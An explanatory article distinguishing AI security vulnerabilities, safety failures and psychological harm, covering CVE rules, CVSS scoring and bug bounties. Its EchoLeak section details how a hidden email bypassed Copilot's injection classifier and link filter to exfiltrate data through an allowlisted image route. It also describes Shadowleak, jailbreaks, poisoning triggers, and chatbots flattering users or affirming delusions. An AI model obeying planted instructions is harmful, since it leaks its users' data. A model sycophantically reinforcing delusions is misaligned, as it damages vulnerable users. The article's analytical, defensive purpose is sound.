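# Security vulnerabilities, safety failures and psychological harm in AI systems: how they are told apart

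## What security, safety and psychological harm mean

AI systems can harm people because someone attacks the system, because a user turns it on others, or because of how it behaves in ordinary conversation. Specialists in computer security, product safety and mental health study these harms separately and use the same few words to mean different things. For example, an attacker might hide instructions in an email that an office worker's chatbot reads while summarising the inbox. The chatbot follows the instructions and sends the attacker a confidential file, and an engineer can look for the flaw that allowed the theft. Another chatbot might spend weeks agreeing with a user who has come to believe that strangers are sending coded messages through the television. This user is worse off even though nobody attacked them or the software, which may have worked as built.

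The label given to a problem in an AI system determines who reads the report, whether the person who found the problem keeps it private until a fix is ready, and which law applies. A company that files two different kinds of problem under "AI safety" will probably send one of them to the wrong team.

### Safety and security before AI

Engineers had definitions of safety and harm long before chatbots existed. The usual reference for safety is *Safety aspects* (2014), also called Guide 51, which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC wrote for committees that draft product standards. *Safety aspects* defines harm as "injury or damage to the health of people", or damage to property or the environment. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and safety is "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Society's current values determine which risks are tolerable. A ladder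 can therefore be safe even if people sometimes fall from it, but ISO and IEC warn that the public tends to think "safe" means protected from every hazard.

The ISO/IEC guide requires drafters of standards to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as well as intended use. This means use that the supplier did not intend but that readily predictable human behaviour can produce, including the behaviour of children, old people and people with disabilities. The guide also defines a vulnerable consumer as someone at greater risk because of age, literacy, physical or mental condition, or lack of access to safety information. A person who confides in a general-purpose chatbot during a psychotic episode would seem to fit both definitions, though the guide predates such products. It sets a fixed order for remedies: changing the design, then adding guards, then informing the user. Information must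 never substitute for a better design. By that order, a small-print warning that the chatbot can make mistakes is the weakest remedy.

Security is a separate job from safety, usually with separate staff. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of aviation, where aircraft standards and flight rules exist to prevent accidents, while passenger screening, reinforced cockpit doors and air police exist to stop people who intend harm. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) distinguishes the two by the direction of harm: safety means that the system does not harm its surroundings, and security means that threats in the surroundings do not harm the system. A safety feature can also weaken security. An emergency maintenance password, for example, gives an intruder another way in.

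That paper proposes separate Chinese terms for safety and security because the single word *anquan* covers both. Russian *bezopasnost* does too, as Qi and colleagues note, and the ambiguity has mattered in diplomacy. When American officials considered sharing nuclear know-how with other countries, they had to distinguish safety from security before they spoke. They often found safety techniques easier to share, because details of security measures could reveal weak points in their own systems.

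### Intent as the dividing line

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) applies the engineering distinction between safety and security to AI, separating the two by intent. It defines AI safety as a system's property of avoiding "unintended harmful outcomes to individuals, environments, or institutions", even when its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use are uncertain. It defines AI security as a system's property of staying "resilient against intentional attacks on its data, algorithms, or operations", so that it keeps its confidentiality (data stay private), integrity (data and functions stay unaltered) and availability (the service stays usable). These three properties are the traditional core of computer security.

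A security problem, on this account, needs an asset, an adversary and a vulnerability. The asset is something of value, such as the model, its training data or the function it performs. The adversary wants to take, alter or break it, and the vulnerability is a weakness that lets the adversary do so. (The CVE programme, which assigns identifiers to publicly disclosed flaws, defines a vulnerability more exactly.) In the email theft, the file is the asset, the sender is the adversary, and the vulnerability is the chatbot's failure to separate text it should read from instructions it should follow. Security specialists call this kind of attack prompt injection.

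The deluded user's case does not fit that scheme. There is no adversary, and the closest thing to an asset is the user's own mind. The chatbot's tendency to agree could count as a weakness, but nobody exploited it. Lin and colleagues describe the aim of safety as preventing physical, psychological or systemic harm, so by their account the case belongs to safety.

In their best illustration, Alice sends Bob a message *m* over a noisy line, together with a checksum, S = CRC(*m*), a short number that a public formula computes from the message. Bob applies the same formula to the message he receives, *m′*, and accepts it only if CRC(*m′*) = S. A 32-bit checksum misses random garbling from static only about once in 4.3 billion times. But if Eve intercepts the message and changes it on purpose, she can use the formula to compute a new checksum for her altered text and send both, and Bob will accept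 it every time.

The defence against Eve is a message authentication code, S = MAC(*m*, *k*), which depends on both the message and a secret key *k* that only Alice and Bob hold. Without the key, Eve cannot compute the right code for her text. A longer checksum would help against static but not against Eve, so more of the same safety engineering would not have made the message secure.

Intent works well as a test in Eve's case, but less well for some uses of chatbots. Lin and colleagues list intentional misuse to produce disinformation among the security problems of chatbots. Yet a user who simply asks for a false news story, and gets it, has not attacked the system's data, algorithms or operations. The user meant to harm a third party, and the system worked. The definition of security does not cover this case, and neither does the definition of safety if "unintended" refers to the user's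 intention. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act through software tools, nevertheless adopts both definitions.

### Average case and worst case

Qi and colleagues compare AI safety and AI security by what each field protects, what it protects against, and how its researchers reason about failure. Safety work mostly protects the world outside the system from accidents, while security work protects particular properties of the system from adversaries. The difference in reasoning is less obvious but probably matters more.

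A safety engineer considers how often a system fails. Let L(θ, *x*) be the loss, or damage, when a model with settings θ receives an input *x*. The engineer collects a large sample of the inputs people are likely to send and looks for the θ that minimises the average loss, E[L(θ, *x*)]. A security engineer cannot rely on the average, because an attacker chooses the input, and so looks for the θ that minimises the maximum of L(θ, *x*) over every *x* the attacker could supply.

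Suppose a chatbot reveals private data whenever it meets one odd string of characters, and the string turns up by accident once in a million conversations. At ten million conversations a day, it would leak data by accident about ten times a day. A developer who halves that rate has done some good. But an attacker who has found the string can use it successfully every time and post it for others to use. The software is the same in both cases, and only the person choosing the input differs. Because a successful attack can be reused, security researchers tend to consider a defence broken once a single attack designed to get past it succeeds, even if the defence stops most others.

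Psychological harm falls between these two patterns. Nobody is searching for the worst input, but an average over all users would still hide the harm, because a user's conversations are not a random sample. A person with a delusion may return to the same theme for hours, argue when the chatbot objects and carry on when it agrees. Without any hostile purpose, such a person can reach a rare and harmful pattern of replies far more often than the average user.

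Qi and colleagues apply their framework to jailbreaks, inputs by which a user gets a model to produce what its safeguards should refuse. Critics had objected that a jailbroken model's bomb-making advice was too naive to endanger anyone. Qi and colleagues reply that the guardrail is itself a property of the system, so breaking it is a security failure even if the advice is useless. The critics' premise has also become less plausible. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. The reply works well as an argument about definitions where a developer has set a boundary, but it doesn't help classify a chatbot's affirmation of a user's delusion if the chatbot had no guardrail against it.

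The framework has an acknowledged grey area. Some people provoke chatbots out of curiosity or for fun, as users did with Microsoft's Tay in 2016, and it is hard to classify them as either adversaries or ordinary customers. Still, leaving safety or security implicit has caused problems. In 2014 the US Food and Drug Administration had to issue guidance so that makers of medical devices would consider cybersecurity, although they already had to follow a framework for managing safety risks. Qi and colleagues also searched Meta's technical report on one of its Llama language models and found "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, with none of those five uses in a discussion of attacks on AI.

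### A disputed vocabulary

None of these definitions is generally accepted. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025), from the networking company, says that security and safety "remain inconsistently defined". The meaning of security is more settled. In Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* (February 2025), experts agreed that AI security means protecting models from hacks, data breaches and poisoned training data. They disagreed about safety, which some limited to reliable functioning and others extended to deepfakes, biased decisions and jailbreaks.

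Definitions of safety and security conflict over misuse. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with expert advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies, defines a safe system as one "unlikely to cause harm, whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions". It limits security to resilience to "technical interference", such as cyberattacks or leaks of source code. Under these definitions, a fraudster who uses a chatbot to write scam letters is a safety problem. Lin and colleagues had pointed to the 2025 edition as an example of usage too broad for precise work, and the new edition is just as broad. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025), from the chipmaker NVIDIA, would treat the same fraudster as a security problem, because it assigns misuse to security, along with data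 theft and poisoning. It leaves safety with matters such as bias, false statements and harmful content.

Even the broad definition fits psychological harm badly. Bengio and colleagues sort risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and they discuss the loneliness of some users of companion apps (chatbots used as friends or partners) under systemic risks. Their glossary defines a malfunction as a failure to operate as the developer or user intended. If a developer designs a companion app to be agreeable and a user wants agreement, the app may be operating exactly as both intended. Read strictly, a definition of safety that includes only misuse and malfunction does not cover harm to that user.

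The same rule can also be either a safety requirement or a security requirement. A rule that an AI agent (a model that can act through software tools) must never delete a customer's files is a safety requirement if the worry is that the agent will blunder, and a security requirement if the worry is that an intruder will give it orders. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) concludes that the name depends on the source of the risk, not the wording of the rule. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) warns that using terms from established safety and security practice without the rigour behind them can give a false sense of assurance. A developer who checks a model's answers to ordinary questions learns something about its safety, but cannot claim from that test that the model withstands attack.

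Governments have also changed the terms they use. The UK set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (UK government, 2023), its founding paper, put both safety and security in scope and listed psychological impacts, manipulation and biased outputs among the societal harms the institute would evaluate. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (UK government, 2025), listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as concerns and excluded bias and freedom of speech. In it, Kyle said the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later he told Parliament that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had always had (Kyle, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

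The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that technology experts were worried the government was turning from safety towards national security.

"Security" in the new name means protecting the country and its citizens, which is not how Lin and colleagues use the word. Most of the dangers on the list are crimes that people commit with working AI systems, which Bengio and colleagues would count under safety. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) also allowed for harm with no human culprit, writing that risks might come from "the models themselves". None of the announcement, the statement and the letter mentions psychological harm, but this does not prove that the institute stopped studying it. The institute now belongs to the Cabinet Office. Its mission, according to the UK government's *AI Security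 Institute* page, is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, which would suit either name.

### Psychological harm

Engineering texts tend to mention psychological harm without defining it. Guide 51 includes "the health of people" in its definition of harm but does not specify whether that covers mental health. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) argues more broadly that fields from cybersecurity to ethics constantly refer to harm but have no agreed list of harms.

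Psychological harm can be defined as damage to a person's mental health or emotional state, such as self-harm, delusion, dependence or lasting distress. Researchers at Northeastern University London and King's College London analysed the effects of chatbots in the journal *JMIR Mental Health*. According to a Russian news report, *Исследование* (2026), they found attachment resembling addiction, worsening symptoms of mental disorders, harmful advice, and self-harm up to suicidal acts. Of these, harmful advice is a possible cause of injury rather than an injury itself, while the others are conditions or acts of the person. Published taxonomies and statutes differ on where the boundary lies.

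Offence is a reaction to content and can pass without causing psychological harm. A user insulted by a chatbot may be angry for an hour but have no condition a clinician could treat. Distress is closer to psychological harm, but a truthful answer about a grave illness also distresses people, so distress counts as harm only if it lasts or is disabling. Blaming the system for it takes further argument. Physical injury can usually be examined and dated, while psychological harm can build up over months, and the evidence for it is largely what the person reports and does. Self-harm involves both, because the injury is physical but its cause is psychological.

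Wellbeing harm is a broader category than psychological harm because it also includes lesser losses, such as isolation or reduced autonomy. Bengio and colleagues report that companion apps have tens of millions of users, and that a small share of them show more loneliness and less social engagement. These effects are wellbeing harm, and they count as psychological harm only for users whose health suffers.

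Showing that a chatbot caused psychological harm is harder than identifying the harm. The 2026 international report describes the evidence on the psychological effects of companions as mixed, according to Finance.ua's *Чат-боти зі штучним інтелектом*, which relays Politico's coverage. Some users say they started using companions to relieve loneliness, so if heavy users turn out to be lonelier than others, the loneliness may have come first, or loneliness and use may each increase the other. The London researchers also stress that users differ in vulnerability, social support and access to other help, so an effect on one person is weak evidence of how another will be affected. Dupré (2026), in *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing*, describes what appears to be the same analysis and reports that extensive use "can be linked to" severe outcomes including suicide, but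 such a link, though it may be causal, does not establish that chatbot use caused those outcomes.

A randomised trial would be the normal way to test whether chatbot use causes psychological harm, and it is feasible for common outcomes such as loneliness. For rare outcomes, it would need too many participants. Suppose that one person in 100,000 develops a certain delusion in a year, and that chatbot use doubles the rate. A trial with an 80 per cent chance of detecting that doubling would need about 2.35 million people in each group, by the standard sample-size formula. It would also be unethical to continue the trial once the danger was clear.

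It is also hard to establish whether a chatbot harmed a particular user, because nobody can rerun that person's last six months without it. A security engineer, by contrast, can resend the malicious email to a test account and see whether the file is sent out. Developers can test how often a model endorses a delusion scripted by a tester. These tests are useful, but they measure the model's behaviour, and linking that behaviour to someone's illness still requires evidence about people.

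### Four questions for real incidents

Since the words shift from one author to the next, four questions sort incidents more reliably than the labels do.

1. Is there an adversary? The sender of the email attacked the chatbot. A user who turns a working system on somebody else is hostile without attacking the system, and a user who sinks into a delusion is neither.

2. Is the thing violated a security property or a person's interest? The theft broke confidentiality, while the deluded user lost health. Some incidents do both: a leak of someone's conversations about their depression breaks confidentiality and may cause lasting distress.

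3. Is there a discrete fix? Engineers can close the route by which the file left and test that it stays closed, even if other prompt injections remain possible. A tendency to agree with users comes from training and shows up across countless conversations. A developer can reduce it, perhaps at some cost to the model's usefulness elsewhere, but may never be able to name the day on which the problem ended.

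4. Does secrecy before the fix protect people? Security researchers practise coordinated disclosure, which means telling the supplier first and the public later, because early publication would arm attackers. The American nuclear officials had a similar reason for holding back security details. With the deluded user there is no attacker to keep in the dark, and while the finder and the supplier stay quiet, other users and their families go without a warning they could have acted on.

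## EchoLeak: when an AI flaw counts as a vulnerability

Until May 2025, a theft much like the one from the office worker's inbox was possible in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software. That January, researchers at Aim Labs, Aim Security's research department, told Microsoft that a single email could make Copilot leak an organisation's internal data to a stranger. The researchers named the flaw EchoLeak, and Microsoft gave it the identifier CVE-2025-32711.

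Before answering a question, Copilot searches the employee's working files. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), the finders' own account, lists the mailbox, OneDrive storage, Office files, SharePoint sites and Teams chat history among the places Copilot searches. Copilot copies what it finds into the model's context, the text that the model reads before it replies. Anything in that context could leak, including earlier parts of the chat and the names of the user and the organisation. Outsiders cannot open a company's Copilot, but it can read the emails they send to employees.

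EchoLeak was a "zero-click" flaw, meaning the victim did not have to follow a link or open an attachment, but they did have to use Copilot. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how the attacker's email could sit unread in the mailbox until the victim made a request that led Copilot to retrieve it, such as asking for a summary of recent mail.

The email had to get past several safeguards. Microsoft ran a classifier to catch hostile instructions, but it missed the ones from Aim's researchers, which were written as ordinary office requests to the human recipient and didn't mention AI. The instructions led Copilot to put the most sensitive material it could see into a web address inside its answer. Microsoft's software removed outside links from answers, but it missed a less common way of writing them. Because the address was supposed to be for an image, the employee's browser requested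 it automatically and sent the data with the request. The browser accepted images only from a list of approved sites, so the researchers routed the request through a Microsoft service on that list. The email also told Copilot not to cite it, and the employee would have seen at most a broken image.

Ravia calls EchoLeak the first zero-click vulnerability in a major AI application. The software developer Willison (2025) was less surprised, having seen similar data thefts in a dozen products, though those required the victim to click. Willison traces all of them to systems that combine access to private data, exposure to text from strangers and a way to send data out.

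Microsoft reserved the CVE identifier on 9 April 2025, according to the public vulnerability database GCVE (2025). It finished fixing the flaw on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. It published the CVE record on 11 June, the day Aim released its findings. According to heise online's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents*, Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer and published the advisory only for transparency.

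The fix blocked particular attack routes. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips the troublesome kinds of link and image from incoming outside text, and that organisations can reportedly stop it from using external messages in some contexts. Other products had the same underlying weakness. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes Shadowleak, a flaw that affected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. An email with invisible instructions could make the feature search the inbox and send what it found to an attacker. Because OpenAI's servers sent the data, the user's browser and the employer's monitoring tools might have shown nothing. OpenAI learned of Shadowleak in June 2025 and fixed it in early August.

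### The CVE rules

The CVE programme leaves most decisions to CVE numbering authorities (CNAs), organisations authorised to assign identifiers within an agreed scope. Many are suppliers that number the flaws in their own products, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak. They work under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), whose version 4.2.0 took effect on 25 August 2026. Changes to the rules do not apply to older assignments, so they do not affect EchoLeak's identifier, but they would apply to a new report like it.

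The definition of a vulnerability has two parts. The first covers "an instance of one or more weaknesses in a Product that can be exploited", causing harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability. The second, wider part covers conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate an "explicit or implicit security policy", so the policy does not have to be in writing. Under the rules, a numbering authority judges what counts as a security policy, and that judgement determines how much wider the second part is.

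Five further rules matter most for AI.

| Rule | What it asks of a numbering authority | Force |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1.2 | Do not count conditions or behaviours without a security impact, such as more access for an attacker, less availability or another breach of security policy | Recommended |
| 4.1.6 | Do not count ways round detection that is imperfect by nature, unless, for example, the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific vulnerability | Recommended |
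| 4.1.13 | Sociotechnical and other changes over time may create new vulnerabilities or new types of vulnerability | Optional |
| 4.2.3 | Do not decide solely on the type of technology, such as cloud or AI | Mandatory |
| 4.4.3 | If a good-faith effort produces no clear decision, assign an identifier | Recommended |

Only rule 4.2.3 is binding. A numbering authority that departs from one of the recommendations breaks no mandatory rule, though it may annoy other participants, who can dispute the decision.

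### Three reports under the rules

**EchoLeak** easily qualifies as a vulnerability. It let an outsider read confidential files, which satisfies the first half of the definition and counts as a security impact under rule 4.1.2. Rule 4.1.6 does not exclude it, because Aim's researchers extracted data, partly through a specific implementation fault: a link filter failed to recognise a standard way of writing links. If they had shown only that their email could get past a classifier and reach the model, a numbering authority would have had good reason to refuse them an identifier, since no classifier catches everything. Microsoft also could not have refused solely because Copilot is an AI product or a cloud service, since rule 4.2.3 mentions both technologies by name.

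Numbering authorities could still disagree about how many vulnerabilities EchoLeak contains. Ravia counts three in the main chain, while Microsoft's record describes one, and either count seems defensible. The rules recommend separate identifiers for flaws that a supplier can fix independently, and a single identifier for conditions that cause a vulnerability only in combination. Microsoft could have fixed the link filter without changing the image route, which supports counting them separately. But neither flaw would have leaked anything if the model had ignored the email, which supports counting them as one.

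Suppliers also differ over whether to assign CVE identifiers to flaws they can repair without their customers' help. Under its CVE assignment policy (2025), OpenAI generally assigns identifiers to vulnerabilities in software it distributes and generally does not reserve them for problems on its own servers. A flaw like Shadowleak would therefore probably get no identifier from OpenAI today, although the victim loses the same data as in EchoLeak. If OpenAI's reason is that customers don't need to act, the CVE rules give it some support, because they treat the need for outsiders to act as a reason to assign an identifier. A refusal based only on the product running in the cloud would be harder to reconcile with rule 4.2.3.

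OpenAI, as the supplier, has only a right of first refusal in assigning an identifier to such a flaw. If it declines to assign one to a vulnerability that is already public, a supervising organisation, called a Root, must decide whether the vulnerability exists. If the Root finds that it does, it must direct another authority to assign the identifier.

**A jailbreak that affects only the user's own session** normally doesn't count as a vulnerability. No one else's data leaks, the service stays up and the software is unaltered, so the first half of the definition does not apply. The second half might, because a numbering authority that accepted Qi and colleagues' argument that a guardrail is itself a property of the system would call the jailbreak a breach of security policy. But rule 4.1.6 would still be an obstacle, since refusal training and content filters are clear examples of imperfect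 detection.

The exceptions in rule 4.1.6 are broader than they seem. If a programming error made a filter skip every message above a certain length, a numbering authority could treat the error as a specific vulnerability in the filter. A universal jailbreak, which works across many topics, is harder to classify because the authority would have to decide whether the safeguard had become "fundamentally ineffective", and the rules set no threshold for that. A safeguard arguably fits that description if one prompt defeats it every time, but it may still be useful if it fails on one attempt in ten. OpenAI avoids the question by excluding jailbreaks from its CVE policy, along with false statements by the model and other problems of "behavior or content". Bug bounty programmes have their own rules about which jailbreaks they pay for.

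Specialists also disagree about whether it is a vulnerability when a chatbot reveals its system prompt, the hidden instructions that developers often give it. Users often talk chatbots into doing this, and Microsoft does not consider it a vulnerability. In November 2026, however, the security company VulnCheck, which is also a numbering authority, assigned CVE-2026-126767 to this behaviour in REMS, a monitoring product from OpsTree Solutions whose chat assistant could be made to disclose its system prompt by a logged-in user. VulnCheck counted this as a small loss of confidentiality and scored it 4.3 out of 10, or medium severity. The disagreement is about whether a system prompt is a secret, which a numbering authority has to infer from what the supplier promised or what users would expect.

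Whether a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability can also depend on the product it is used in. If the chatbot could open other customers' accounts and the same prompt made it do so, the user would have gained access to those accounts, and the jailbreak would count as a vulnerability for the same reason as EchoLeak.

**A model that flatters users into bad decisions** fails at rule 4.1.2. Suppose a chatbot praises a user's plan to put all their savings into a hopeless business, and the user goes ahead. Such a report is plausible, since an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made it markedly more flattering. The user has lost money and perhaps their health, but the chatbot's data stayed private, nobody tampered with it, and it was available throughout.

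Two arguments could be made for giving this case an identifier, but both are weak. The first relies on the word "behaviors" in the definition. The behaviour has to allow a violation of security policy, and a duty to give honest advice is not obviously a security policy. The second relies on sociotechnical change under rule 4.1.13. The rule's own examples are faster computers that make old encryption insecure and a declining tolerance for sending data unencrypted. In both, people learned or decided that an existing technology no longer kept attackers out. A change in attitudes to flattery would not have that effect.

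Rule 4.2.3 does not help the report either, because the numbering authority would not be refusing it for involving AI. It would also refuse a report about a flattering horoscope program that used no AI. Rule 4.4.3 favours assignment only where the authority cannot reach a clear decision, and this decision is clear. The one complication is rule 4.1.1, which recommends that authorities accept a supplier's finding that its own product has a vulnerability. If a developer declared flattery a vulnerability, rules 4.1.1 and 4.1.2 would conflict, and neither is mandatory.

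The answer would change if an attacker had caused the flattery. Suppose a fraudster had planted documents in the training data so that the model praised a worthless investment. The user might read the same words and lose the same sum, but the fraudster would have compromised the system's integrity.

### Can a model have its own CVE?

The CVE record for EchoLeak lists Microsoft 365 Copilot as the affected product. It omits GPT-4, the OpenAI model that Ravia says Copilot ran on, although the theft depended on the model's tendency to follow instructions in whatever it read.

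NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* defends this arrangement. A model on disk is a file of numbers, called weights, that other software loads and runs. According to NVIDIA, most proposals for model CVEs concern one of three things: flaws in the software around the model, tampering in the supply chain, or statistical behaviour, such as memorising training data or misreading inputs that an attacker has altered. NVIDIA would assign CVEs to the surrounding software, use supply-chain checks against tampering and leave application designers to contain the statistical behaviour.

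NVIDIA would ask whether the model failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is specific to that model, so that a CVE identifier would help users find and fix it. It expects both answers to be no almost every time. For example, any model open to unlimited queries will reveal something about its training data, so a CVE for one such model would only describe something true of all of them. NVIDIA compares this to SQL injection, an attack in which a website passes a visitor's text to its database as a command. Engineers fix the website, because the database is working as it should when it runs the command.

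A November 2026 record for DeepSeek-Reasonix, an open-source program, fits this account well. It locates the flaw in a single function of one source file. Versions up to 2.52.0 are affected, so users can tell from their version number whether they need to upgrade to 2.53.0. Nobody had to retrain a model to fix the flaw.

Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used a team of AI agents to classify about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025. About 1.57 per cent concerned AI. Traditional vulnerabilities in the AI supply chain made up 1.05 per cent of all records (roughly 1,300), and attacks specific to AI made up 0.52 per cent (about 670). These figures are consistent with NVIDIA's claim that most of the problems are in ordinary software, but they support it only weakly, because the list contains only what numbering authorities accepted. If those authorities reject reports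 about models, few will appear on the list, however common the problems are.

NVIDIA makes an exception for poisoned training data. An attacker who plants a hidden trigger during training leaves a reproducible fault in a specific weight file, and users need to know whether they have that file. NVIDIA thinks checking where data and weights came from will often handle this better, but accepts that a CVE may be warranted.

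There are reasons to go further than this exception. NVIDIA reads the CVE definition as requiring a breach of confidentiality, integrity or availability, and omits the half about behaviours and security policy. Its comparison with databases is also open to doubt, because a programmer can prevent a database from treating a visitor's text as a command, but no equally reliable method exists for language models. The Common Weakness Enumeration's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* states that a model often cannot tell malicious instructions from legitimate ones.

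That entry, CWE-1427, is in a companion catalogue to CVE that lists types of weakness rather than individual flaws. It covers products that build prompts from outside data in a way that makes the model confuse a user's input with the developer's instructions. Most of the causes it lists are in the application's design or configuration, but one is training that "does not account for potentially malicious inputs". Part of the cause, and presumably part of the fix, can therefore lie with the model's developer.

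By mid-November 2026, 29 CVE records cited CWE-1427, the entry for prompt injection. This undercounts prompt injection because, under the entry's guidance, another category may fit when the product should not have trusted a third-party source or when the issue is jailbreaking. Microsoft filed EchoLeak under CWE-74, a general category for injection flaws.

CVE rule 4.2.14 covers products that are vulnerable because they rely on another product. If there is a secure way to use the other product, each application that uses it insecurely must get its own CVE. If there is no secure way, one CVE must cover the shared problem. The dispute then becomes a technical question of whether developers can use models securely. NVIDIA's position implies that they can. Willison's analysis suggests that they sometimes can, since an assistant with no way to send data out could not have leaked anything through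 EchoLeak. But an email assistant that never reads email from strangers would not be very useful. For products that need all three of Willison's ingredients, the case for a shared CVE is stronger, though NVIDIA could still object that it would describe a whole class of technology and would not help anyone work out what to install.

Some security companies object to the gap for practical reasons. Zafran argues that without CVE-like identifiers for problems specific to AI, each researcher describes the same poisoning technique differently, which makes it harder for defenders to write detection rules or set repair deadlines. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* also calls for new AI vulnerability standards inside established frameworks such as the CVE programme. Both companies sell security products and would benefit from more shared data, but the argument for common names is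 sound and was the reason for creating CVE identifiers. Common names don't require attaching identifiers to models, though, since a separate catalogue of attack techniques could also supply them.

The CVE programme set up an AI Working Group in August 2024 to settle such questions, and the work has been slow. In January 2025, the CVE Program (2025) reported that the group had surveyed its members on which cases deserved identifiers and got "surprisingly mixed results". The group was already drafting guidance by then, according to the CVE Board's minutes of 8 January 2025. By the summer, according to Board minutes from mid-2025, the guidance had become a playbook for sorting reports and assigning identifiers, with a first draft due on 7 July.

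The group presented the draft playbook at a CVE Board meeting on 1 October 2025. The minutes describe it as a guide for organisations that release products containing AI, covering prompt injection and flaws in how software loads model files. The group emphasised that most issues arise in applications of models, which is close to NVIDIA's view but allows for exceptions. Members had not decided whether to issue the playbook as a white paper or a blog post, and it is unclear whether the programme ever published it. The August 2026 rules do not list it among the further documents that numbering authorities may need to consult.

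### How severity scores treat harm to people

Microsoft rated EchoLeak's severity 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) rated it 7.5 (high). Both used version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual scale for software flaws. How the scores are calculated explains the gap and shows why the scale is of so little use for psychological harm.

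CVSS 3.1 rates the loss of confidentiality (*C*), integrity (*I*) and availability (*A*) as high, low or none, worth 0.56, 0.22 and 0. It combines them into an impact subscore:

ISS = 1 − (1 − *C*)(1 − *I*)(1 − *A*)

Microsoft and the NVD both rated the loss of confidentiality high and the loss of availability none. Microsoft rated the loss of integrity low, which makes its subscore 1 − (0.44 × 0.78 × 1), or about 0.66. The NVD rated the loss of integrity none, so its subscore is 0.56.

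A second part of the formula measures how easy the attack is. Both organisations gave EchoLeak the maximum, 3.9, because an attacker could work over the network without an account, special conditions or any action by the victim. An employee's ordinary use of Copilot evidently did not count as such an action. The organisations also disagreed about scope, which is whether the damage spreads beyond the part of the system that contains the flaw. Microsoft decided that it did, which raised its score. Although the two organisations agreed on what the attacker could steal, their scores differ by 1.8 points and fall in different severity bands. Scope accounts for 1.1 of those points and integrity for 0.7.

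No term in the formula measures harm to people. Leaked lunch menus and leaked therapy notes can receive the same score if the software loses control of its data to the same degree. If *C*, *I* and *A* are all zero, the subscore is zero and CVSS sets the whole score to zero. The chatbot whose flattery ruined its user would therefore score 0.0, even if it had done the same to a million people.

CVSS 4.0, released in 2023, includes a measure of harm to people, called Safety. A supplier can mark it "present" if exploiting the vulnerability could cause consequences that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety equipment, ranks as "marginal" or worse. On that standard's usual scale, "negligible" means minor injuries at worst, "marginal" means major injuries to one or more people, and the higher ranks mean deaths. The scale suits a flaw that lets an intruder alter the dose from an infusion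 pump or disable a car's brakes.

Safety is one of several optional additions to a CVSS 4.0 score. Suppliers often leave it empty, and marking it present does not change the number. An organisation that uses the product can raise its local score if a loss of integrity or availability could injure someone. VulnCheck's CVSS 4.0 score for REMS has no Safety value, which is reasonable for a leaked system prompt.

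The metric would be of only limited help with psychological harm. It applies to vulnerabilities, so a reported flaw has to meet the CVE definition before anyone considers the harm it might do to people. If an attacker used prompt injection to make a counselling chatbot urge its users towards suicide, that would be a vulnerability, and the supplier could mark Safety as present because people could die. If the attacker only deepened a user's delusion, the supplier would have to decide whether a lasting mental illness is a "major injury", on a scale that engineers built around physical accidents. If the chatbot did either without an attacker, there would be no vulnerability to score.

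Microsoft (2023) introduced a severity scale for AI as an extension of the company's "bug bar", the list it uses to rank reports from outside researchers. Severity depends on the security impact, with allowance for how easy the attack is. Under the current version, a prompt injection that lets an attacker steal another user's data is critical if the victim doesn't have to do anything, as with EchoLeak, and "important", one step lower, if the victim has to click.

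The current version deals separately with harmful content. Its categories include hate speech, sexual content, help with chemical or biological weapons, and self-harm, which covers content that promotes suicide or encourages behaviour that may lead to "physical or psychological injury". Flattery is not listed, though Microsoft does not treat the list as complete. For these reports Microsoft decides only whether the issue is in scope for investigation, and it assigns no severity rating "at this stage". It considers the context, including how far the model went and how the user was interacting with it. Microsoft therefore gives its highest severity rating to a zero-click leak of one employee's inbox but no rating to a chatbot that encouraged a user to attempt suicide. It may investigate the second report just as urgently, but outside researchers have no published rating from which to predict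 what it will do. Jailbreaks also had no agreed severity ranking, and Anthropic has drafted a scale for them.

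## Jailbreaks: what bug bounty programmes accept and refuse

In a bug bounty programme, a company pays outsiders to report flaws within a scope it sets in advance. OpenAI opened one in April 2023 on Bugcrowd, a platform for such programmes, and by March 2026 it had rewarded reports of 409 vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine. In November 2026 OpenAI raised its top payment, which is for exceptional critical findings (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*).

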